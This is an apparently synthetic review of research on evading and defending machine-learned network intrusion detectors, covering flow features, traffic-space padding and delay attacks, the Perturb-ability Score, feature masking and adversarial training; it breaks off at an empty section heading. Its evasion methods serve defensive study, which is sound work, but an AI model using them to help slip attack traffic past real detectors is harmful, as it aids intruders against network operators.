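# Defending machine-learned network intrusion detectors against evasive traffic

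## How learned detectors read traffic and what an evading attacker can change

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. The first systems searched packet contents for signatures, which are patterns of known attacks that analysts wrote by hand. Encryption now hides much of that content, and inspecting every packet takes a lot of computing power. Many newer systems therefore use summaries of the traffic, such as the number of packets sent each way, their sizes, and the time between them. A learned detector uses a trained model instead of signatures to classify the traffic.

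Learned detectors can catch variants of attacks for which nobody has written a signature, but they are vulnerable to evasion. An attacker can pad, delay or add packets to change the numerical summaries of traffic that the model uses, and after enough change the model may classify the attack as ordinary traffic. Defenders have tried to prevent this by choosing features that attackers cannot easily change, training on manipulated traffic, combining detectors, flagging manipulated inputs and proving limits on what a manipulation can achieve. How well these defenses work depends on which changes an attacker can make to a connection, and therefore on how the detector turns packets into numbers.

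### From packets to a verdict

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual deployment. A border router forwards traffic to the detector, software extracts features from it, and a trained model uses those features to classify the traffic as legitimate or malicious. Most systems classify flows, which are records that each summarise all the packets two endpoints exchange in one connection.

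The extraction software opens a record at the first packet of a connection. It treats the sender of that packet as the forward side and the responder as the backward side. Under TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, a connection normally ends with a closing packet, which also closes the record. UDP, a simpler protocol, has no closing packet, so the software closes the record after a timeout. *UNSW-NB15*, an overview of a public dataset by the German research group FKIE-CAD, reproduces some finished records. One of them, for a name lookup, shows 2 packets and 146 bytes forward, 2 packets and 178 bytes backward, and a total duration of 0.0014 seconds.

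Numbers like these form the feature vector. The model turns the vector into a score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold sets the false-positive rate, the share of benign flows that raise an alarm. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) scored 20,000 benign flows and placed the threshold at the 99th percentile, so that about 1% of benign flows would exceed it. On later benign traffic from the same recordings, the rate rose to between 1.4% and 1.6%.

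Features fall into groups according to whose packets they describe:

- Forward features cover the packets of the side that opened the connection, for example their number, mean size or spacing.
- Backward features cover the answers.
- Two-way features, such as duration, total bytes per second or the ratio of backward to forward bytes, mix the directions.
- Cross-flow features cover several connections at once. In KDD'99, an older benchmark whose documentation OpenML hosts, some of them describe the connections that went to the same host in the past two seconds. Slow scans may probe only once a minute, so others use a window of 100 connections to the same host.

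Some detectors don't use flow records. Kitsune, a widely studied research system, instead updates running statistics of packet size, count and jitter with each new packet. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested attacks on both kinds of system and found those with flow features slightly harder to evade. Neither kind inspects packet contents, so both are suited to detecting attacks that rely on volume or repetition, such as denial of service (flooding a server until it fails), port scans, password guessing and botnets. They are not suited to detecting a malicious database command inside a single request.

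### An example flow

Suppose an attacker controls a client that sends 10 packets of 100 bytes each and receives 8 packets of 500 bytes each. The exchange lasts 2.0 seconds from the client's first packet to its last, and the detector flags the flow. The attacker then pads each sent packet by 50 bytes and adds 0.1 second to each of the 9 gaps between sent packets. We assume the server's responses stay the same size.

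| Feature | Packets it describes | Original | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward bytes | forward | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Mean forward packet size | forward | 100 bytes | 150 bytes |
| Mean forward gap | forward | 0.22 s | 0.32 s |
| Backward bytes | backward | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Mean backward packet size | backward | 500 bytes | 500 bytes |
| Duration | both | 2.0 s | 2.9 s |
| Total bytes per second | both | 2,500 | 1,897 |
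| Backward-to-forward byte ratio | both | 4.0 | 2.67 |

The attacker never touched the server, and the backward byte count did not change. The ratio still fell by a third because the attacker controls its denominator. The backward byte rate also fell, from 2,000 to 1,379 bytes per second, because the same responses were spread over a longer connection.

The manipulation requires 50% more forward bytes and 45% more time. To change a feature by a given amount, an attacker must give up some bandwidth, speed, reliability or attack effect, and how much varies widely between features. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks* (2024) places the longest forward gap among the features that are easy to change and the destination address among the hard ones.

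### Feature space and traffic space

Researchers simulate evasion in two ways. In a feature-space attack, they edit the numbers in the feature vector, whether or not any real traffic would produce them. In a traffic-space attack (many authors write "problem space"), they change real packets, and the features change only through the detector's own extraction step. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of duration, which can be raised in feature space by overwriting one number, while raising it in traffic space means altering the malware so that it waits between messages.

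Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give the general definitions. Applied to a detector, let z be the packets and φ the extraction step, so that x = φ(z) is the feature vector. The model assigns x one score for "malicious" and one for "benign". Write f(x) for the first minus the second. A feature-space attacker looks for a change δ that solves

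minimise f(x + δ), where δ obeys a set of rules Ω,

and succeeds if f(x + δ) falls below zero. The rules in Ω might cap the change to each feature or forbid some features from falling. A traffic-space attacker needs a sequence of packet operations T such that f(φ(T(z))) is below zero.

The second task is harder because φ has no inverse. Many packet sequences give the same record, some records correspond to no packet sequence, and the extraction software provides no gradient to guide the search. An attacker who has found a promising x + δ therefore cannot simply compute the packets to send. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Changing real traffic to alter one feature also alters others. For example, delaying packets in the example flow to lengthen its duration also lowers its byte rate, which may help or prevent the evasion.

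Zaro measured how often edited features contradict one another. The attacks could alter 42 of 82 features. Zaro checked the results against eight arithmetic identities, such as bytes per second being equal to total bytes divided by duration. Every clean test flow satisfied all eight. On average, each identity failed in 74% to 93% of the edited flows, depending on the attack and its size. In the example, such a record would show 5,500 bytes and 2.9 seconds but still 2,500 bytes per second.

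According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a study of attacks on industrial networks, this framework explains why feature-space success rates systematically overestimate what real traffic can achieve. But in Zaro's next experiment, recomputing the dependent features after every editing step removed the broken identities, and the attacks worked about as well as before. Under a very large budget of changes, a small neural network caught 18.7% of the attack flows without the repair and 20.7% with it, a difference within the noise between runs. Making the features consistent therefore does little to stop an attack. It also does not guarantee that anyone could send the repaired flow. If feature-space tests do overestimate the attacker's success, the reason is probably limits that no check on the record alone can enforce.

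### What real traffic permits

A realizable perturbation is a change that some valid packet sequence produces while the malicious activity still succeeds. An attacker can pad or delay a packet but cannot, for example, answer a server's message before it arrives. The attacker also cannot alter packets already sent, and so must choose each change before the flow's final statistics are known. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack that handles this by forecasting the features of the live flow, and it reached at least 64.2% evasion on most of the classifiers tested. Padding, delaying and adding packets mostly increase byte totals and durations. Averages can rise or fall, since a few small extra packets lower the mean packet size.

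Protocols also limit what an attacker can change. A receiver discards packets with faulty headers (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*), and many features are flags or codes that can't be changed by small amounts.

A manipulation can meet all of these constraints and still ruin the attack. Vitorino and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a systematisation of research on realistic evasion, give the example of Slowloris, which ties up a web server by holding many connections open. Their server closes any connection after 30 seconds of silence, and the original flow leaves 20 to 30 seconds between packets. They consider three edited versions, any of which might fool a model. With gaps of 22 to 28 seconds, the attack still works. With gaps of 18 to 32 seconds, it is harmless because the server closes the connection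 before the late packet arrives. The third version has a minimum gap of 26 seconds and a maximum of 24, which is impossible. They derive two tests from this example: validity, meaning that the flow obeys the structure of network data, and coherence, meaning that it keeps the characteristics its class of attack requires.

Han and colleagues built such limits into their attack. They kept every original packet in its order, added packets only from the attacker's side, and capped the added packets and time. The tighter cap let the attacker add one packet for every five originals and take twice as long, while the looser one allowed one for every two and five times as long. In most cases the looser cap raised the success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the cap.

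Han and colleagues also replayed the altered traffic in a test network to see whether it still did harm. A botnet's scan found the same 8 devices as before, but the added delays reduced the bandwidth of flooding attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy object that existing traffic-space attacks lack this kind of check. The replay is a limited counterexample, because Han and colleagues altered recorded traffic offline rather than a live attack.

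### What the attacker knows and controls

Apruzzese and colleagues assume an attacker who already controls one or more machines inside the network, and they rate how realistic five kinds of power over the detector are. Access to the training data or the model's internals is unlikely, because both sit on well-protected machines or with an outside vendor. Partial knowledge of the features is realistic, because detectors compute similar statistics and an expert can guess some of them. Feedback on the detector's verdicts is hard to get, because alarms go to the security staff. An attacker might infer verdicts from a system that automatically blocks what it flags, or buy the same commercial product and experiment on it, but probing a live network takes time and may set off other defences. The fifth power is how deeply the attacker can manipulate the detector's input. Editing features directly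 is among the least realistic options, because it requires control of the extraction software. By these ratings, the most plausible attacker changes real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no training data.

Studies usually reduce the attacker's knowledge to three labels. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, a gray-box attacker knows part of the system, and a black-box attacker knows nothing of its internals. Attacks with the same label can assume different levels of access. Some black-box attacks rely on thousands of queries to the model, whereas Vitorino and colleagues expect a real attacker to learn the model's verdict only from whether the whole attack succeeds. elShehaby and Matrawy would not call an attack black-box if it assumes knowledge of the feature set.

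elShehaby and Matrawy consider attackers' lack of knowledge about the detector one of the main reasons evasion remains impractical. Han and colleagues tested this on Kitsune with an attacker who could not see the detector's verdicts. Their attack hid 99% of the detected botnet traffic when the attacker knew the exact features, and still hid 83% when the attacker knew none. For a port scan, the figure dropped from 98% to 36%. Keeping the features secret helped a great deal against the port scan but little against the botnet, so it is an unreliable defence. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence itself, is a harder test.

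An attacker's control over the connection matters as much as their knowledge. elShehaby and Matrawy treat backward features as out of the attacker's reach because the receiving system determines them, and Zaro left them unchanged for the same reason. This assumption holds when the attacker targets someone else's server, but not when an infected machine reports to the attacker's own server, because the attacker then controls the replies too. In the example flow, adding 250 bytes to each of the 8 replies would raise backward bytes to 6,000 and bring the ratio back to 4.0.

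### Counting successful evasions

The attack success rate is the share of manipulated malicious samples that the detector classifies as benign. Studies use different denominators for this rate. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious flows before manipulation and 600 afterwards, and the 100 flows it missed at first stay missed. The success rate is 40% if all 1,000 flows count, because 400 now pass. It is 33% if only the 900 flows originally caught count, because 300 of those now pass. If the attacker found a valid manipulation for only 500 of those 900, and the study counts only those 500, the rate is 60%.

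Han and colleagues measure evasion success as the share of originally detected malicious traffic that goes undetected after manipulation. They also report a stricter version, which is lower if the attacker's added packets trigger alarms. Zaro reports the detection rate over all attack flows, which is 100% minus the success rate over all flows. The choice of denominator hardly matters for detectors as accurate as Zaro's, which caught at least 99.9% of known attacks before manipulation, but it matters a good deal for weak ones. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, a simple model caught 73% of the traffic in a distributed flooding attack, and manipulation hid 37% of that. Roughly 54% of all the malicious traffic therefore went undetected, well above the published 37%.

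Most such measurements come from a few public datasets. The University of New South Wales produced UNSW-NB15 with a commercial traffic generator, and the dataset holds 2,540,044 records and nine types of attack. CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contain attacks staged on test networks. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2018* page lists seven scenarios for the later set, from password guessing to infiltration from inside. Several of the attack studies that Apruzzese and colleagues review use CTU-13, a collection of botnet traffic captures.

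These data have known faults. UNSW describes the normal activity in its dataset as real, but FKIE-CAD lists it as synthetic, produced by the same generator as the attacks. The records also depend on the software used to extract them. The version of UNSW-NB15 in the University of Queensland's *NetFlow v3 Datasets* has 2,365,424 flows. Earlier researchers found systematic errors in the flow records and labels of CIC-IDS2017. Zaro used a corrected release and still removed 384,774 of about 2.1 million flows, nearly all of them exact duplicates. Duplicates inflate a detector's results when copies of the same flow appear in both the training and the test data.

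## Choosing features by what they cost the attacker to change

An attacker can change some features for a little bandwidth or time, and can change others only by ruining the attack. One defence is to leave the cheap features out of the model. The attacker can still pad and delay packets, but the numbers that the model uses stay as they were. The argument for this defence runs as follows:

1. To evade a learned detector, an attacker must change at least one feature that the model uses.
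2. There are features that the attacker cannot change without breaking the attack, or cannot reach at all.
3. These features alone still separate attacks from benign traffic.
4. A model built only on these features therefore catches attacks and resists evasion.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since a model that receives the same record produces the same output. The second is a claim about networks, and its truth can depend on the attack. Adding ten seconds between packets would barely affect a botnet client that reports in once an hour, but it would make a flooding attack ineffective. The third is a claim about data, and anyone can test it by removing features and retraining the model.

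### The Perturb-ability Score

elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *Introducing Perturb-ability Score (PS) to Enhance Robustness Against Problem-Space Evasion Adversarial Attacks*, propose a rule for deciding which features an attacker can change. They assume an attacker who can alter packets but not the extracted records, and who doesn't know which features the model uses. The score rates each feature from 0 (practically out of reach) to 1 (freely changeable) and has five parts:

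- P₁, header fields and function, is 0 if the feature is a strict header field (the destination port, the protocol, or an IP address in a TCP flow) or if changing it would break the connection or the attack. Otherwise it is 1.
- P₂, possible values, is 1 if the feature takes more than 255 values and 0 if it never varies. For v values in between, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 2)/253, so a yes-or-no feature gets 0.5.
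- P₃, correlated features, is 1 − 0.05 × min(c, 10), where c is the number of other features that correlate strongly with this one.
- P₄, access, is 1 for any feature that is not a backward or cross-flow feature. A backward or cross-flow feature also gets 1 if it correlates highly with one forward feature, 0.5 if it correlates with several, and 0 if it correlates with none.
- P₅, flow-wide statistics, is 0.5 for means, standard deviations and other features that require changes throughout the flow. Otherwise it is 1.

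The figure of 255 comes from image recognition, where a pixel can take about that many values and an attacker can adjust it freely. Correlations between features lower the score because they limit which changes an attacker can make together. For example, an attacker can't lengthen a connection while shortening all of its gaps.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the five parts:

PS = (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅)^(1/5)

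With a geometric mean, a single zero makes the whole score zero. An ordinary average could give the destination port a score as high as 0.8, even though an attacker who changes it no longer reaches the intended service.

elShehaby and Matrawy sort the features into three classes. A feature with a score of exactly 0 has low perturb-ability, and one with a score of 0.87 or more has high perturb-ability. Everything in between is medium. The cut-off of 0.87 is the fifth root of 0.5, which is the score of a feature with one part at 0.5 and the other four at 1. The table works out three scores, with assumed numbers of correlated features.

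| Feature | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | P₄ | P₅ | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest forward gap, one correlated feature | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | high |
| Mean forward packet size, three correlated features | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.84 | medium |
| Mean backward packet size, no correlated features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | low |

A small change in score can move a feature between the medium and high classes. The mean forward packet size would score 0.87 and count as high if it had no correlated features, but a single correlated feature lowers its score to 0.86, which counts as medium. The longest forward gap would stay in the high class even with ten correlated features.

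A feature is in the low class only if one of the parts of its score is zero, because the smallest possible score above zero is 0.57. Except for features that never vary, this depends on judgements about whether a change would break something and whether the attacker has access. The strictest form of the defence keeps only the low class, so its protection is only as good as those judgements. The judgement about access is open to doubt wherever an attacker can influence the server's replies.

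On UNSW-NB15, the score places 25 of 47 features in the low class, 4 in the medium class and 18 in the high class. On a corrected release of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, it places 38, 19 and 31 of 88 features in those classes. Zaro chose the 42 editable features out of 82 on the simpler basis that attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers or how the protocol frames the exchange. Those 42 features are 51% of the total, close to the combined share of the medium and high classes, which is 47% on UNSW-NB15 and 57% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

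Not every feature in the low class is useful to a detector. The flow's identifier scores 0, but it only labels the record, so elShehaby and Matrawy drop it. They also convert the destination address to a geographic region and the destination port to an application name before training.

The score is an incomplete measure of control cost because it rates how feasible a change is but doesn't count the extra bandwidth, the added delay or the lost attack effect. How much the padding and delay in the example flow hinder the attacker depends on the attack. The score also ignores direction. An attacker can easily raise the forward byte total by padding, but lowering it means sending less of the attack. elShehaby and Matrawy mention an alternative by Chen and colleagues, who keep the easily changed features and train the model with separate costs for raising and lowering each one. That comes closer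 to measuring the attacker's actual cost, but it works only for models made of decision trees, while deleting features works for any model.

### What is left for the detector to use

elShehaby and Matrawy tested three ways of taking the changeable features away from the model. In the first, removal, they dropped the medium and high classes and trained the model on the rest.

The other two ways use masking, which replaces a feature's value with a neutral one, such as its average in the training data. If ν is the neutral value and τ the chosen cut-off, the model receives ν in place of the feature's value x whenever the feature's score is at least τ. Masking during both training and use has nearly the same effect as removal, because a column that always holds the same number carries no information, but the model keeps its input format, so the surrounding software needs no changes. Masking only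 during use needs no retraining, so an operator can switch features off in a running system.

The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of attacks caught) and has a maximum of 1. The three defended versions use only the low class of features. The botnet captures are recordings of real malware traffic from the Stratosphere Laboratory. The random forest combines the votes of a set of decision trees, and the support vector machine here separates the classes with one straight boundary.

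| Version | Neural network, UNSW-NB15 | Random forest, UNSW-NB15 | Random forest, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Support vector machine, botnet captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.956 | 0.961 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| Removal | 0.954 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Masking in training and use | 0.954 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Masking only in use | 0.948 | 0.941 | 0.975 | 0.442 |

Removing the features barely reduced detection performance. elShehaby and Matrawy anticipate the objection that the defence discards information, and reply that researchers may have been using more features than they need. Keeping the medium class as well brought no clear improvement, so they prefer the stricter version that removes it.

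Masking only during use is riskier, because the model has learned to rely on features that are now set to the same average value for every flow. On the botnet captures, the support vector machine's recall fell to 31%. Reweighting the classes, recalibrating the model's scores and moving the threshold brought its F1 score for malicious traffic back up to 0.82. These adjustments make the method somewhat less simple, and in other models masking only during use mainly added false alarms.

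These results support the third premise for known attacks on public datasets, but they may not hold on real networks. Some of the retained features may work only because of quirks in how the researchers staged the recordings. The tests also used the same types of attack in training and evaluation, so they don't show how a reduced model handles new types. Even detectors with a full set of features can do badly on unfamiliar attacks. When Zaro left one family of attacks out of training and then tested on it, average detection across families was 76.2% for a random forest and 22.8% for the weakest of four models. Deleting half the features could raise or lower these rates.

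### Attacks on the reduced detectors

To find out which features attackers change in practice, elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed eight papers on traffic-space attacks and listed the features that each technique would affect. Most were in the high class and a few in the medium class. The gaps between forward packets, the lengths of those packets and the size of their payloads came up repeatedly. They based the list on their reading of the papers and made no new measurements.

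elShehaby and Matrawy then ran a traffic-space attack from Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) on the botnet captures, extracting the features with the same software as the original study. The attack adds a few random bytes to packets, and the attacker knows nothing about the model and receives no feedback. Before any defence, padding UDP packets succeeded in 39.4% of attempts against a support vector machine and 38.4% against a convolutional network. Padding TCP packets succeeded in 22.5% of attempts against the support vector machine and never against the convolutional network. The attack's success rate was already 0% against the other two models, a plain neural network and a random forest. With removal or either form of masking, it was 0% against all four.

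A second test used two feature-space attacks from Alhussien and colleagues, who had added rules to keep the edited records plausible. The rules hold some features fixed, keep others within valid ranges and preserve the dependencies between them. The first attack, used against a set of boosted decision trees, queries the model repeatedly to estimate how its output responds to small changes. The second, used against a neural network, relies on full knowledge of the model to search for the smallest change that evades detection. Even with the rules, a quarter of the records from the second attack did not resemble valid traffic.

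On UNSW-NB15, the attacks succeeded in 897 (19.79%) and 2,706 (59.70%) of 4,533 attempts. Masking during use reduced both rates to 0%, even when it covered only the high class. The two models kept F1 scores above 0.99 in this test.

elShehaby and Matrawy compared this with adversarial training. They generated 12,666 manipulated samples from a training set of 27,544, which took 40 minutes for one attack and 44 for the other. After retraining, the success rates were 0.81% and 3.89%, or 17 and 82 successes in 2,110 attempts. The authors conclude that masking is the better defence, since it is cheaper and doesn't depend on which attacks the defender happened to train on. The cost advantage is real. The difference in success rates means less, partly because the two defences faced different sets of samples, but mostly because of how masking produces its zero.

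### Why the success rate is exactly zero

A record x consists of the features that the attack changes, u, and all the others, v. If the defender deletes or masks everything in u, the model's score is a function of v alone, g(v). The attack turns (u, v) into (u′, v), so the score stays g(v). elShehaby and Matrawy count an attack as successful only when it changes a correct verdict, so the success rate is 0% for every possible g, even one that detects attacks poorly.

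In their results, for example, the support vector machine with masking only during use had an attack success rate of 0%. But it missed 69% of the malicious flows in the botnet captures before anyone had manipulated them, so an attacker would have no need to evade it.

A rate of 0% therefore shows that an attack did not usefully change the retained features, but it does not measure how well the model would perform if one did. The result is informative in the padding test, because the attack altered real packets and the features that the extraction software computed from them did not change in a way that mattered. But padding is a narrow attack that acts mainly on packet sizes. In the feature-space test, a rate of 0% is nearly guaranteed, because the features the attack may edit are largely the ones the defence masks. The adversarially trained model still used every feature, so its rates of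 0.81% and 3.89% do measure how it responded to changed inputs.

elShehaby and Matrawy argue that a defence which stops feature-space attacks must also stop traffic-space attacks, since real traffic is subject to more constraints. This follows only if the feature-space attacker was free to make every change that real traffic can produce. If the rules hold a feature fixed and a real attacker can move it, the feature-space test will miss the problem.

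Sheatsley and colleagues found that an attacker who could change just five randomly chosen features succeeded half the time, which suggests that a few remaining changeable features are enough for evasion. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that the experiment was done in feature space, and that their defence probably leaves the attacker with fewer than five. Their reply is sound if the score has classified the features correctly. If it has wrongly rated several changeable features as hard to change, the detector depends on features the attacker can still use, and has lost others that might have helped detect the attack.

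### Deleting the features that a simulated attack exploits

In 2021, three years before the score appeared, Han and colleagues attacked their own detector, measured which features the attack exploited, and deleted those features.

Their attack has two stages. The first finds targets in feature space with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One network edits malicious records, while the other learns to tell edited records from benign ones and substitutes for the real detector, whose outputs the attacker never sees. A penalty keeps each edited record close to the original. The second stage searches for delays and added packets that bring the traffic's features as close as possible to a target.

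The penalty is meant to limit the extra time and packets the attacker needs. To check that it does, Han and colleagues compared the distance between original and target records with the overhead needed to cover it. On botnet traffic the correlation was 0.87, so distance in feature space was a good guide for limiting overhead in this attack. Aiming at the nearby targets instead of ordinary benign records usually raised the evasion rate by 10 to 20 percentage points.

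The defence, which they call adversarial feature reduction, scores each feature by how far the attack managed to move it. For one flow, let d be the distance between a feature's original value and its target, and d′ the distance that remains after the manipulation. The feature's proximity is

r = 1 − d′/d

A feature that started 10 units from its target and ended 4 units away has a proximity, r, of 0.6. The feature loses r points if the flow evaded the detector and gains 1 − r points if it did not. A feature's score is its average points over all flows. If r is 0.6 for every flow and 70% of the flows evade detection, the score is 0.7 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.30. The defender deletes the features with the lowest scores.

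Han and colleagues compared three defences on the Kitsune detector with six kinds of attack traffic. Adversarial feature reduction deleted the worst 20% of features. Ordinary feature selection also deleted 20%, but kept the features most useful for telling attacks from benign traffic. Adversarial training used 80% of the target records from the attack's first stage, with correct labels.

Adversarial feature reduction was the most effective defence, cutting the evasion rate by more than 50% in most cases. Ordinary feature selection helped in some cases. Adversarial training did little, and its effect varied with the type of traffic. The paper's explanation is that adversarial training makes targets harder to find but leaves the vulnerable features in place for the attack's second stage to exploit. The training examples may also have made the training less effective, since they were target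 records that no real traffic had to match. None of the defences changed the F1 score by more than 5%.

Kitsune's design may have made deleting features unusually effective. It divides its features into groups and gives each group to a separate small neural network. The 10% of features that the attack exploited most were spread over more than half the groups, so deleting a few features protected many networks.

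This result is more informative than a 0% success rate, because evasion fell even though the reduced detector still used features that the attacker could change. But the ranking comes from one attack with one budget of delays and added packets, and a different attack might exploit features that this one left alone. The Perturb-ability Score relies on an analyst's judgement of what attackers can reach, rather than on a particular attack. A simulated attack on real packets could test that judgement, since any feature in the low-perturbability class that changed substantially would be misclassified.

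### Fewer features or costlier features

Removing features the attacker can change also shrinks the feature set, and a smaller set might be harder to attack regardless of which features remain. *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, by McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues, describes a trade-off between accuracy and the "attack surface". Each added feature gives the model more information but also gives the attacker another value to adjust. A successful attack can spread small changes across many features, but when there are few, the changes have to be larger and are easier to notice.

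Researchers trained a neural network to separate distributed flooding attacks from benign traffic in the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, and it made no errors on unaltered flows. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts all features at once by a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error. Accuracy fell to 58.57%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Next they repeatedly deleted the feature that the attack had changed most and retrained the model. Accuracy under attack rose to 78.63%, and accuracy on unaltered flows did not drop.

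The number of features they had to delete depended on the size of the step. For the smallest step, cutting to about 50 features cancelled the attack's effect. For a step twice as large, they had to cut to about 20, and for one three times as large, even cutting to 20 did not fully cancel it. In a related experiment, McCarthy and colleagues ranked the features by importance and found that keeping the top 20 gave a good balance, though accuracy on unaltered traffic was then only about 85%.

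None of this accounts for what real traffic permits. The attack could change any feature, including the destination port, and the paper leaves realistic limits to future work. The most important feature in the set of 20 is the total length of forward packets, which an attacker can raise by padding them. A feature set can therefore do well against this kind of attack and still be easy to manipulate.

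elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, studied the number of features on a larger scale. They tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with between 12 and 123 features. From 30 features upwards, attacks succeeded more often as the number of features grew. But several models with 12 features were easier to fool than models with 30. The authors' explanation is that each of the 12 carries so much weight that any sizeable change to it affects the verdict. The smallest set also detected attacks less well, with F1 scores between 0.960 and 0.978 against at least 0.995 for the larger sets.

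Networks with fewer layers were also harder to fool, and a simple model with few features did better than deeper models with all the features and adversarial training. The attacks were again in feature space, and elShehaby and Matrawy chose the features by how well each one separates the classes. The study therefore supports using fewer features but does not test their score.

Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Feature Selection for Adversarially Robust Cyber-Attack Detection*, also chose features by relevance. They ranked 83 features with five statistical methods and kept only those that every method gave at least 1% of the total relevance. This left 26 features for CIC-IDS2017 and 22 for HIKARI21, a more recent dataset with encrypted traffic. They compared these sets with one of 24 timing features. They attacked four tree-based models for up to 15 rounds, using records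 edited to keep the ranges and correlations found in each class of traffic. The table shows the share of malicious flows that the models still caught, from the worst model to the best.

| Dataset | Timing features | Consensus features | Consensus features with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | under 0.1% | 8–46% | 96–98% |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | 0.01–0.1% | 0.5–13% | 91–99% |
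| HIKARI21 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01–1.6% |
| HIKARI21, improved | 0.01–15% | 5–51% | 73–74% |

The consensus set was better than timing features alone on three of the four datasets, but without adversarial training it usually left most attacks undetected. The likely reason is that a relevant feature can still be easy for an attacker to change. On CIC-IDS2017, the two most relevant features were the longest and the average idle time, and an attacker can lengthen both by waiting. Errors in the data also seem to explain part of the gain over timing features, since the gain was much smaller on the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. Neither set was useful on the original HIKARI21, where the models caught at most 25% of malicious flows even before the evasion attack.

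Vitorino and colleagues obtained their best results by combining feature selection with adversarial training. A defender who selects features that are hard for an attacker to change could also train on manipulated traffic to protect any remaining features that the attacker can change.

Two later studies separate changeable features from fixed ones, but only to restrict the attacker, not to design the detector. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves the changeable features of each attack flow towards the average benign flow, and warns that its rules do not guarantee traffic that anyone could send. Zaro restricted the attacks but let the detectors keep all their features. The four detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of attack flows when the changes at most roughly doubled a typical feature.

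Zaro's result suggests that deleting easily changed features may not always be worthwhile. Those detectors used all of these features and lost few detections, perhaps because the 40 fixed features were enough to identify the attacks. Kitsune lost nearly all of its botnet detections to Han and colleagues' attack. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, including the type of detector and the kind of attack. But they suggest that a defender should first measure how much a detector depends on its easily changed features, for example by masking them and comparing the outputs, and delete them only if that dependence is strong.

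## When server-side and two-way statistics are still within the attacker's reach

The strictest form of feature selection keeps many backward features because the other side of the connection produces them. An attacker may still be able to influence these features, depending on who runs the server and how it responds to a request. The assumption that they are out of reach has to be tested in four cases: an outsider who attacks someone else's server, a request that changes the reply, malware that reports to the attacker's own server, and features that combine the two directions.

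### Someone else's server

The premise is strongest when an outsider attacks the victim's server. The server's software determines the length of a login refusal or an error page, and its operating system sets the starting value of the time-to-live (TTL), a counter that drops by one at each network hop. An attacker cannot change either without first taking over the server, and attacking a different service instead means giving up the original target.

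Even here, some backward features are safer than others. Under TCP, the receiver acknowledges incoming data, often with packets that carry no content. Suppose the client in the example flow spreads its data over more packets, and the server sends four extra acknowledgements of 40 bytes each, headers included. The backward packet count rises from 8 to 12, and the mean backward packet size falls from 500 to 347 bytes, but the largest backward packet is still 500 bytes. Against this kind of attacker, the maximum backward packet size is a more dependable feature than the mean.

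### Requests that change the replies

On many servers, a client can increase the backward bytes by requesting a larger file, while sending almost no extra forward bytes. The Perturb-ability Score partly accounts for this by treating a backward feature as reachable if it correlates with forward features. But elShehaby and Matrawy measure only linear correlation, and they measure it across all the flows in a dataset. On a file server, the length of a request is a poor predictor of the file's size, so the correlation could be close to zero. The score would then rate the reply size as out of reach, even though the client chooses the file.

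Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, measured how much an attacker can change backward features without modifying the server. They used a tool that guesses passwords for SSH, a remote login protocol, and can be set to make either one guess or several per connection. They ran both versions between two machines in a real smart-home network with more than 35 active devices. The table shows how the flow records change when one connection carries several guesses instead of one.

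| Feature | Change |
|---|---|
| Forward packets | +60% |
| Backward packets | +155% |
| Backward packets that carry data | +189% |
| Backward-to-forward ratio | +58% |
| Duration | +416% |
| Sum of forward gaps | +416% |
| Sum of backward gaps | +417% |
| Backward packets per second | −51% |

The server ran the same software throughout, but its side of the record changed more than the attacker's. The ratio follows from the two packet counts, since 2.55 divided by 1.60 is about 1.59. The backward gaps grew almost exactly as much as the forward gaps, because a login server replies when the client sends something. An attacker can therefore control much of the timing of the replies by timing the requests.

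This weakens the explanation for the 0% success rates under feature selection. A reduced detector's output is guaranteed to stay the same only if the attack doesn't change the retained features. If a different way of guessing passwords changes those features too, detection depends on how well the model handles unfamiliar values.

### Different commands on the same machine

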